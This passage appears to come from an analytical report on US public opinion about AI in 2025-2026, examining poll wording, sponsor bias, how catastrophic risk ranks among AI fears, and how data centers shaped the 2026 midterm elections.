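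When the firm polled on the subject again at the end of September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

The figures of 30% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 don't show that opposition nearly doubled, because the 2025 question had a separate answer for people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety. In 2026 many of them presumably counted as opponents, since no such proof exists. Many voters probably oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it, but the two totals from 2026 show only that at least 19% of voters hold both views.

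### Why people want AI slowed

People may want AI slowed because they fear for their jobs or distrust its makers, rather than because they fear extinction, and a question about pace doesn't distinguish between these reasons. But Quinnipiac put all its questions to one sample, so its totals set some limits on how much support for slowing AI overlaps with each concern.

Since 77% of adults favoured slowing or stopping AI and 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, at least 50% must be in both groups. This means at least 65% of the people who want AI held back have some concern about survival. The same calculation gives a similar result for distrust. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 51% of adults both distrusted them and wanted AI held back. The figures are therefore equally consistent with concern about extinction and distrust as motives,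 and many people no doubt have both.

Many people who aren't worried about survival still support safety standards. Overall, 86% of adults supported the standards, while 73% were at all concerned about survival. So at least 13% of adults, about half of those who weren't concerned, supported the standards.

Annenberg Public Policy Center provides the more direct evidence, because it broke down the demand for regulation by what people expect from AI. The share who said the government had done too little was 83% among those who thought AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be very negative, 57% among those who expected equal good and bad, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. Pessimists were more likely to say this, but they do not make up most of the 65% who said it overall. People who expected a very negative impact account for about 18 points of that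 65%, and people who expected an even balance account for another 18.

"Very negative" also covers much more than catastrophe. Respondents were pessimistic about household utility costs and mental health, and 41% of those with jobs worried about losing work or hours to AI. There was anger at the companies too. A science teacher in Utah complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI firms "do whatever they want".

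The Bryson Gillette poll came closest to asking respondents for their reasons. It listed possible risks of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good or bad reason not to develop such AI.

| Risk of superhuman AI | Good reason not to develop it, all adults | High scorers on AI capabilities | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
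| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

Extinction tied for first, but the scores for all the risks fell within five points of each other. Mass unemployment, which the firm listed as a risk of AI at the level of human experts, got 61%. A respondent who took extinction literally ought to find it a far better reason than a change in society's values, but people had little chance to show this in the rating format. Respondents may also have been expressing general unease about the technology, in which case any risk on the list would have scored about the same.

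The answer scale seems to have confused some people. It ran from "very good reason" to "very bad", and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant that extinction is too unlikely to count, but others could easily have picked "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. If so, more than 66% actually count extinction as a reason, and the figures for the other risks need a similar correction.

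In the knowledge columns, extinction is the top reason among high scorers and shares last place among low scorers, a gap of 31 points, compared with 14 for unemployment. This gap may overstate how much understanding AI makes people take extinction seriously, because the score partly measures alarm about AI as well as knowledge. The firm's test covered whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believed it can scored higher, and they would naturally be more afraid of extinction. People who described their own knowledge as advanced leaned the other way, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

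### Sponsors with a stake in the answer

Much of this polling comes from organisations that want a particular result. A sponsor can influence the figures without faking them, by choosing the wording and which results to publicise.

The AI Policy Institute has paid for a large share of the polls that campaigners quote. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a list of surveys from an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes an August 2023 YouGov poll for the institute in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. Another institute poll, in January 2024, found that 77% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Neutral pollsters tend to get lower numbers on similar questions. Pew found 63% and AP-NORC 64% for "too fast", and Annenberg found 65% for too little regulation. On the 2023 statement, the institute got 70%, while Rethink Priorities, which has its own ties to people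 working on AI risk, got 59%.

The institute's figures are about ten points higher in each comparison. The questions and dates differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect of sponsorship. But the neutral polls on pace and regulation are more recent, and warnings about AI have grown louder since 2023, which should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

The slant is visible in the wording of the January 2024 poll, which found that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". A voter who likes regulation for any other reason would still choose that candidate, and would then appear to agree about the risks. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports another poll by the institute, in which 73% preferred mandatory safety measures combined with government approval before release,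 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. People who wanted the safety measures without government approval had no option that matched their view.

Bundled questions also appear outside the institute's polls. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs could give either answer, so the 81% doesn't show how much support each goal has on its own.

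FGS Global, a communications consultancy, says it surveyed several countries to help businesses lead the debate on AI, so it had no obvious motive to inflate public support for AI safety. Its *Radar Pulse* (2026) reports that 63% of the public want AI safety to take precedence over the global AI race, and that this holds as firmly in the United States as elsewhere.

AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg also found majorities for slower AI development and for regulation, so sponsors with a stake in the answer can at most have exaggerated those majorities. The majority against building superintelligence is less certain. If sponsorship inflated that result by ten points too, opposition would fall from 58% to just under half.

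### What people would give up for a slower pace

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But 77% of the same sample wanted development slowed or stopped, so most respondents saw a slower pace as a benefit of the standards rather than a drawback.

Competition with China, President Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown, is a better test. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a highly important goal of AI policy, well below the share who said the same of human control. Labow adds that the parties largely agree on the importance of control but differ on the importance of competing with other countries. Respondents only rated the goals, though, and did not have to choose between them.

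FGS Global's question did make respondents choose, at least in general terms, and they chose safety by a wide margin. In an older poll, from June 2024, America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling effort, found that about two in three voters preferred policies that limit AI development to policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. But when the project asked whether the bigger problem was rapid AI development in the United States or China becoming the world leader, 43% picked China, 36% picked rapid development, and 22% did not know. Republicans chose China by 47% to 35%, and Democrats chose rapid development by 41% to 37%.

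Voters favored limits by two to one, yet a plurality were more troubled by China. Both answers can be sincere, because a voter may want limits while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway or that China would accept similar ones. The phrase FGS Global used, "the global AI race", is also less specific than China taking the lead, and may sound less worrying. Opinion may have changed since 2024. Support for slowing AI probably depends partly on whether people think China would slow down too, and when a question doesn't specify this, respondents can make their own assumptions.

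Many people accept the argument about rivals but still want limits on developing superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it, yet 64% wanted it never developed or held back until proven safe. At least 23% must therefore have held both views.

The prospect of losing AI's benefits could weaken support for slowing development more than rivalry does. When FGS Global showed people practical benefits of AI, 46% of its American respondents moved to a more positive view. The firm measured this change in general attitude immediately after making the case for AI, and it may not last or alter anyone's view of regulation. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, while 64% thought the chance of such systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a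 good reason not to. If Quinnipiac had said that slowing down would delay new medicines by several years, the 77% would probably have been smaller.

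## Where does catastrophe rank among the harms people fear from AI?

When pollsters ask the same people about several harms from AI, most say they worry about the danger to humanity, but it rarely ranks first. Political manipulation and job loss usually worry more people. But the order depends heavily on the question's format. When people answer in their own words, they mention control over AI more often than jobs.

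### Six fears in one poll

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 offers the most direct comparison. The polling firm Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults from a panel based on probability sampling, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Most of the detailed results appear in Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*

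| Possible harm from AI | Worried or agreed |
|---|---|
| Political chaos caused by US rivals | 77% |
| Too many people permanently out of work | 71% |
| Uncontrollable consequences | 67% (14% disagreed) |
| AI replacing in-person relationships | 66% |
| Electricity use | 61% |
| Risk to the future of humankind | 58% (20% disagreed) |

The danger to humankind comes last of the six, 19 points behind political chaos. However, respondents were apparently asked whether they were concerned about chaos, jobs, relationships and electricity, but whether they agreed with statements about humankind and uncontrollable consequences. On the future of humankind, 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who took a side, 74% agreed, so part of the gap may come from people who had no opinion.

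The wording of the top item probably also raised its ranking. It named an enemy as well as a harm, so people who distrust China or Russia may have said yes without thinking much about AI. Respondents had also seen political fakes themselves. A month before the poll, President Trump posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested, as BusinessWorld notes in its report on the results. The poll is now more than a year old, and the danger to humankind may rank higher after the alarming news of September 2026.

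These fears overlap a lot. At least 35% of adults must have both worried about political chaos and agreed that AI could put humankind at risk. That is at least 60% of those who agreed AI could put humankind at risk. On another question, 47% said AI was bad for humanity and 31% said it was not. So at least 11% saw a risk to humankind's future but did not call AI bad for humanity. These people may think a disaster is possible but unlikely, or they may also expect large benefits.

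Danger to humanity doesn't always rank below job loss among people's concerns. In the Bryson Gillette survey, slightly more people said extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI than said mass unemployment was a good reason not to develop AI at the level of human experts.

### Job loss is often a fear for other people

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) thought it would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, and 14% were not sure. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, seven in ten also thought AI would cut jobs. These answers measure belief, so a retired person could expect job losses without being worried about them.

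Far fewer people fear for their own work. Gallup's figure of 27%, which Saad reports, covers only workers, but surveys that asked the same people about the country and about themselves also find a gap. *America's Biggest AI Concerns* (Gaudiaut, 2025) describes a Statista survey in which 41% of adults thought AI could replace millions of jobs and 23% saw their own job as threatened. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States, but only 30% said it hurts their personal lives (Balara, 2026).

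Job loss came second in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, even though many of the people who worry about it are worried about somebody else's job. This complicates the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that people engage poorly with dangers that don't touch their own lives. A catastrophe may seem remote from daily life, but that can't be the only reason it worries fewer people.

### Manipulation, deepfakes and scams

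In the Statista survey, manipulation (46%) and misinformation (45%) ranked slightly above the loss of millions of jobs. The chart's title begins "Scams, Fake-News, Jobs", which suggests manipulation included scams. Futurism reports that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) were the top concern in a 2025 poll of more than 1,400 Californians.

Many people doubt that they could spot AI-made content. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew survey of 5,023 adults, found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

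Scams are harder to rank because they fit into several categories. If someone fears that a scammer will use a cloned voice to steal her mother's savings, a pollster might count that fear under crime, misinformation or privacy. When such answers are split among these categories, the fear of scams can look less common than it is.

The best recent source on everyday harms is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults what kind of impact AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years.

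| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a very negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 45% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 40% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 32% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 28% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 25% |

Catastrophe was not on the list, so the table can't show where it would have ranked. Job loss ranks behind privacy and children's safety when pollsters include them, despite the attention it gets. The order also varies by age. Among adults under 30, 67% expected harm to the environment, almost as many as expected harm to jobs (69%). Among those aged 65 and over, 35% expected harm to the environment and 50% expected harm to jobs.

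Most people seem to have a fairly settled view of AI in general. The center had interviewed 1,241 of the same people a few months earlier, and their answers about AI's overall impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. Random answers would give a correlation near 0, and perfectly consistent ones would give 1. The correlation doesn't show whether people also have a settled view about extinction.

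### What people write in their own words

When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why, 17% wrote about control over AI and 9% about job loss, as New Space Economy (2025) reports. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* adds that 18% wrote about the accuracy of information and 11% about malicious uses such as crime. One reply could count in several categories.

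Control therefore came up nearly twice as often as jobs, which may surprise campaigners who prefer to talk about jobs. Job loss ranks much higher when people can name several fears. The AI developer Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and Coinlive reports that 64% cited job loss as their top fear, 56% becoming mentally dependent on AI, and 52% misinformation. These shares add up to 172%, so many people must have named more than one "top" fear.

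Not everyone who wrote to Pew about control was thinking of a catastrophe. One man in his sixties thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI" and expected upheaval for everyone. He seems to worry at least as much about slow legislation as about machines escaping human control. But some of the people who wrote about malicious uses may have been thinking of mass killing.

A rating question in the same survey suggests that the open-ended answers leave out many people's concerns. In the rating question, 51% of adults said they were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. But only about 15% of all adults (27% of the 57% who rated the risks high) gave lost skills or connections as a reason. At least seven in ten of the strongly concerned adults therefore didn't mention it, some because they had rated the risks lower and Pew didn't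 ask them why. Likewise, the roughly 10% of all adults who wrote about control are a minimum for how many worry about losing it.

### Electricity bills

Electricity ranks first mainly when the question is about data centers. A Politico poll asked 2,093 respondents to choose the main drawback of building them, according to Plautz and Marshall (2026) in *What do people know about data centers?*. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss as AI improves. Because the question was about data centers, the result does not show that Americans fear AI's effect on their bills more than its effect on jobs. Even on this question, respondents aged 18 to 24 put job losses first, at 30%.

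The newer figures have the same limitation. Issues & Insights (2026) asked people what would concern them most about a large data center near their community, and 37% chose higher electricity costs while 21% chose greater demand on the grid. Someone very worried about rogue AI would probably still answer this question with a local concern. Researchers also disagree about whether electricity is the main objection to data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which effects on community life mattered more.

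Electricity ranks lower among people's concerns when polls ask about AI itself. It was ten points behind jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and in the Statista survey 27% cited power consumption while 41% cited the loss of millions of jobs. In the Annenberg center's survey of February and March 2026, 38% expected AI to have a negative impact on household utility costs, and 26% were not sure.

The Politico question also shows how the list of options can change a ranking. It split electricity into costs and blackouts, which together got 53%. As a single option, electricity would have beaten job loss by a much wider margin. Catastrophe's share could be divided in the same way if a pollster listed engineered pandemics, loss of control and AI-driven war separately.

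### How equal ratings can hide a clear preference

Ortutay and Sanders report nearly equal ratings for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but this may not mean that the public cares about both equally.

A hypothetical pollster asks all 100 adults in each of three towns whether they are concerned about AI taking jobs, whether they are concerned about AI escaping human control, and which concerns them more.

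In Avon, 75 people are concerned about both, 60 of them slightly more about jobs and 15 slightly more about control. Five are concerned only about jobs and 4 only about control. The remaining 16 are concerned about neither, so they decline to choose. Brook is the same, except that 60 of the 75 are slightly more concerned about control and 15 about jobs. Cole is the same as Avon, except that the 60 people who are slightly more concerned about jobs in Avon are not concerned about control at all in Cole.

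| Town | Concerned about jobs | Concerned about control | Choose jobs | Choose control | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avon | 80 | 79 | 65 | 19 | 16 |
| Brook | 80 | 79 | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| Cole | 80 | 19 | 65 | 19 | 16 |

Avon and Brook have identical ratings but opposite forced-choice results. Avon and Cole have the same forced-choice results, but most people in Avon are concerned about control and most people in Cole are not. Ratings can show that a fear is widespread, and a forced choice can show which of two fears more people put first, but neither can show both.

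Asking how strongly people feel helps somewhat in ranking their fears. In the Annenberg center's survey, the shares expecting harm to children's safety online and to jobs were only three points apart. But children's safety led by eight points in the share expecting a *very* negative impact, which suggests that more people would pick it if they had to choose between the two.

### Harm by people and harm by machines

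In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of the forced-choice questions, this one is the closest to the subject of catastrophe.

Both options are about harm to humanity, so the question doesn't make people choose between everyday fears and catastrophic ones. Some of the 52% who chose misuse may have been thinking of scammers, and others of a dictator who uses AI to fight a war or hold on to power permanently, so they can't all be counted as having everyday fears. The top item in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, political chaos, is also ambiguous because it could mean a nasty election or a civil war.

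In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, and 33% chose autonomous agents. At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about survival but did not choose agents, which is more than half of everyone who was concerned. Some of them probably think humans will turn AI against humanity, while others fear both and had to pick one.

In the CBS News poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry. So a majority can share this fear when asked about it by itself, even though only a third put it ahead of misuse. Avon's residents answer similarly.

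### A failure that kills a tenth of humanity

Other dangers already outranked catastrophe before the public had chatbots. In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and threats to data privacy among the most important problems AI might cause. In the same survey, 12% expected that AI able to outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks would be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction.

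Each respondent saw five of 13 problems, chosen at random. They estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). One problem was an accidental failure of AI in the military or in critical infrastructure that kills at least 10% of all humans. Another, called value alignment, was that AI might unintentionally make decisions that go against its users' values, "such as physically harming people".

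In Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), respondents on average rated an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity as less important than value alignment. Zhang and Dafoe think people were weighting their answers by probability. The failure would presumably matter far more if it happened, but respondents thought it less likely. If so, a low importance rating for a catastrophe doesn't mean that people are indifferent to it.

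The numbers fit this explanation only partly. Respondents did think the failure less likely, but they rated its group of problems only about five points less likely, on average, than the group that included value alignment. A tenth of humanity was more than 700 million people in 2018. If respondents had multiplied the size of each harm by its probability, a five-point difference could not have ranked the failure below value alignment, unless they imagined that value alignment would also harm hundreds of millions. It seems more likely that they took the probability into account but not the full number of deaths.

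The survey's format may also partly explain this result. Only about one respondent in eight saw both problems, so most people never compared them directly. The averages are still comparable because the problems were selected at random, but they differed little, and all 13 fell between 2 and 3. The scale also stopped at "very important", so someone who gave value alignment that rating could not rate the death of a tenth of humanity any higher.

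## Where does AI rank among the issues people vote on?

AI ranked far below the cost of living as a voting issue in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI's political importance came mostly from data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. The share of voters who said that AI or its data centers mattered to their vote ranged from 1% to more than half, depending on the question.

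### Six measures of AI's importance

In AP-NORC's October survey, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote, about half the share that named health care (69%). EconoTimes gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the 1,119 adults, so chance can't explain the gap. EconoTimes reports results for only five issues, and AI may have ranked lower than fifth if AP-NORC asked about others. In the same month, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

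Few people name AI when they have to pick a single issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave this result in a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

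Those two questions apparently offered a list of answers. In July, Pew Research Center instead asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they would most like their congressional candidates to talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9%. Pew lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI isn't among them.

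The AP Voter Poll, probably the largest survey of the election, reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News also reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten voters for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration and the Iran war, so AI's share must be small.

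The highest figure comes from the exit polls. Over half of voters (reportedly 56%) said that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

| Pollster | Date (2026) | What people had to do | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | November | Say what drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News | October | Name the most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% |
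| Pew | July | Name one issue candidates should talk about, in their own words | AI | Under 4% |
| Gallup | October | Rate an issue's importance to their vote | Data center construction | 30% extremely important |
| AP-NORC | October | Say which issues were among the most important in their vote | AI | 35% |
| Exit polls | November | Judge how much one factor mattered to their vote | AI data centers | Over half crucial or major |

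### Why the format changes the result so much

The same person can be counted in the highest of these figures but not in the lowest. Suppose a developer plans a data center two miles from Carla, the invented home-care aide whose rent went up. When a pollster asks for her single most important issue, she still says housing costs. When she can name several, she includes AI. When an exit pollster asks whether data centers were a major factor in her vote, she says yes, because she checked where both candidates stood on the one near her. In an election with many voters like Carla, these three questions would produce figures of single digits, a third and over half without anyone changing their mind.

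Other issues also get smaller percentages when people can name only one. Pew's results show this well because it asked registered voters from the same panel to rate issues and to name just one, a few months apart. The ratings come from *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026).

| Issue | Very important to their vote (September–October) | The one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about (July) |
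|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 29% |
| Health care | 68% | 5% |
| Immigration | 59% | 7% |
| Foreign policy | 57% | 4% |

AI's share drops from 35% in AP-NORC's survey to under 4% in Pew's, which is proportionally similar to the drops for health care, immigration and foreign policy. Only the economy kept as much as a third of its share. Health care fell by 63 points, which doesn't mean that 95% of voters are indifferent to it. The comparison suggests that AI is an ordinary second-rank issue, which many voters take into account but very few put first. It is imperfect, because people may want candidates to talk about an issue other than the one that decides their vote, and because concern about AI grew between July and October.

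Ratings also have a weakness, because people who are excited about an election tend to rate everything as important. Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues in Gallup's October poll as more important than Republicans did, so some of the 30% for data centers may reflect how eager Democrats were to vote.

Politicians seem to have been thinking of the single-digit figures. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, while AI and data centers together got 6%, including 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff. If politicians respond mainly to issues that they think the public ranks high, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, then they had little reason to focus on AI that spring. The staff would have been roughly right about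 voters' top issues, but would have missed how many voters ended up considering data centers at all.

### What the exit polls asked

CBS News and Reason both describe the exit poll question as one about AI data centers, though some other accounts say that AI in general was a major factor for most voters. A voter worried about superintelligence but with no opinion on data centers might have said they were not a factor, while a voter who likes AI but fears a higher electricity bill might have called them crucial. The result is a poor measure of how many people voted on AI as a technology, and a worse one of how many voted on catastrophic risk.

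Reason's subheading overstates the answers by saying that a majority called data centers "a top issue". Calling them a major factor is a weaker claim, since a voter can have six or seven major factors but only one or two top issues. CBS News says that data centers were not the most crucial issue. If voters resembled those in NBC's October poll, only about one in twenty of those who called data centers a major factor would also have called them the country's most important issue.

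An issue can also be a major factor for voters without changing how they vote. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data center in their own area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, and CBS News (2026) reports the same for Ohio, where opponents supported the Democrat Sherrod Brown for the Senate. Opponents would favor Democrats to some extent even if data centers had no influence on their votes, because Democrats already dislike data centers more.

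*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community in an August survey of 1,000 adults. If the parties were of equal size and everyone voted for their own party, 59% of these opponents would vote Democratic even if data centers changed no votes. The researchers suggest that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related. They may be right, but a correlation between opposing data centers and voting Democratic is not enough to show it.

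### Forty of 41 local votes

Local ballot measures give better evidence of what people will do. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 contests on November 3, of which the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that favored them. The pollster Alex Lundry, who tracked the results on election night, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that the restrictive side won 46 of 47 contests, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The counts differ at least partly because of Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums or pauses and Bonatesta lists three.

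In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents put the decision on the ballot by petition. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. That measure didn't use the words "data center". Across all the contests, the restrictive side averaged 76% when the ballot used those words and 64% when it did not.

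Opposition was about as strong when the vote had consequences. Lundry reports that opposition to data centers averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted them, 79% in votes on specific projects and 78% in votes on complete bans. The votes took place in different towns, so the comparison is loose, but people with no real view would probably have hesitated more over a ban than over an advisory vote. The opposition to data centers that pollsters find is clearly more than a tendency to agree with survey questions.

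The ballot measures are still weak evidence of how high AI ranks among voters' concerns. They let people vote on data centers separately, so a voter can ban a data center and then choose a representative entirely on housing. The towns also weren't a random sample, since many of the contests took place where people were already angry about a project, and the 260,000 votes were well under 1% of those cast nationwide. Polls suggest that other places would have voted the same way, though. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, according to EconoTimes.

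The measures put to voters apply in the same way whether a building trains a dangerous AI system or stores family photographs. In Grove City, Ohio, a new rule requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, now requires financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives. Other towns changed zoning or banned buildings above a certain power use. Someone who fears extinction from AI could still vote for a ban in the hope of slowing AI down, but the developer may build in another county.

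### What the campaigns talked about

Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to NPR's analysis of data from the advertising firm AdImpact. MPR News (2026), which carried the analysis, reports that the two parties largely made the same argument, that data centers got too many tax breaks, pushed up electricity bills and needed reining in.

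Democrats often linked data centers to living costs. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated the Republican Senator Graham with ads calling her "Data Center Darline". The ads accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about her constituents' living expenses (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). A billboard in Minnesota for the Democratic House candidate Jake Johnson read "We need lower prices, not data centers." In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included a hard line on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

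None of these slogans mentions extinction or loss of control. NPR counted ads about data centers, so its total can't show how many ads mentioned catastrophe, but the arguments it found in both parties were about money. Campaigns test their messages, and voters ranked the economy far above every other issue, so it made sense to tie data centers to it. As a result, voters heard much more about how AI would affect their bills than about whether it threatened their survival, and this partly shaped how much weight they gave each concern.

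Campaign groups focused on AI reportedly spent $72.3 million on the elections. That total is not comparable with NPR's $45 million, because these groups can pay for ads about any subject that will help their candidates. According to Newsweek, Graham alone received $4.5 million of AI money and lost.

Even the argument about bills may not have won many votes. According to *Reason*, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* shortly before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Democrats who led with data centers in their ads also tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. *Reason*'s explanation is that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing data centers because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats in difficult races, who would have done worse anyway, may also have been quicker to try a new line of attack.

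The parties' similarity on AI goes beyond data centers. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share among the 12 policy areas that Daniller and colleagues report. The budget deficit came next with 33%. Another 22% agreed with the Democrats on AI and 23% with the Republicans. AI's low rank therefore partly reflects the choices voters have, and AI might rise quickly if one party took a clearly different position.

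### Whether AI decided any races

Commentators agree on most of these facts but disagree about what they mean. Reason's Christian Britschgi, who favors data centers, thinks voters punished President Trump and his party for supporting them. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and data centers were the part voters could see. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

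Newsweek makes the most specific case that AI hurt incumbents. It scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. That doesn't follow, because most of the Republicans who kept their seats may have been boosters too. On data centers, the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 and the average Democrat scored 1.97. Republicans lost badly that year, so most of the defeated incumbents would have had pro-data-center records even if no voter cared about the issue. Testing the claim properly would require comparing how often boosters and other Republicans lost in equally competitive seats.

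The parties were close together on the same scorecard's other four subjects, including safety. So if Republicans did lose seats over lawmakers' records on AI, the reason was more likely data centers than anything those lawmakers had said or done about dangerous AI systems.

There were also many other reasons for Republicans to lose. Kiley and colleagues found that the president's approval was 30% in early October, and that 44% of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against him, compared with 19% who thought of it as a vote for him.

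The campaign groups' records raise a similar problem, because a group's success rate depends on which candidates it picks. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups in favor of accelerating AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. Transformer agrees and adds that groups campaigning for AI safety did well, and some people credit those groups with winning races. But any group would have had a good record in 2026 if it backed mostly Democrats, and a poor one if it backed mostly endangered Republicans. Crediting the safety groups would require evidence that their candidates did better than similar candidates without their help. The results do show that supporting AI safety didn't stop candidates from winning, and that the industry's money couldn't reliably protect its allies.

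Reason argues more convincingly that some of AI's importance to voters may be hidden in other categories. A voter who blames data centers for a higher electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that the cost of living is the most important issue. NBC would then count that voter under living costs, and its 3% figure for data centers would understate how much they mattered. This is plausible, and close to Lundry's view that data centers moved voters through their bills. Counting these voters would raise the measured importance of data centers but not of catastrophic AI risk.

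### Bills, land and water, or fear of AI itself

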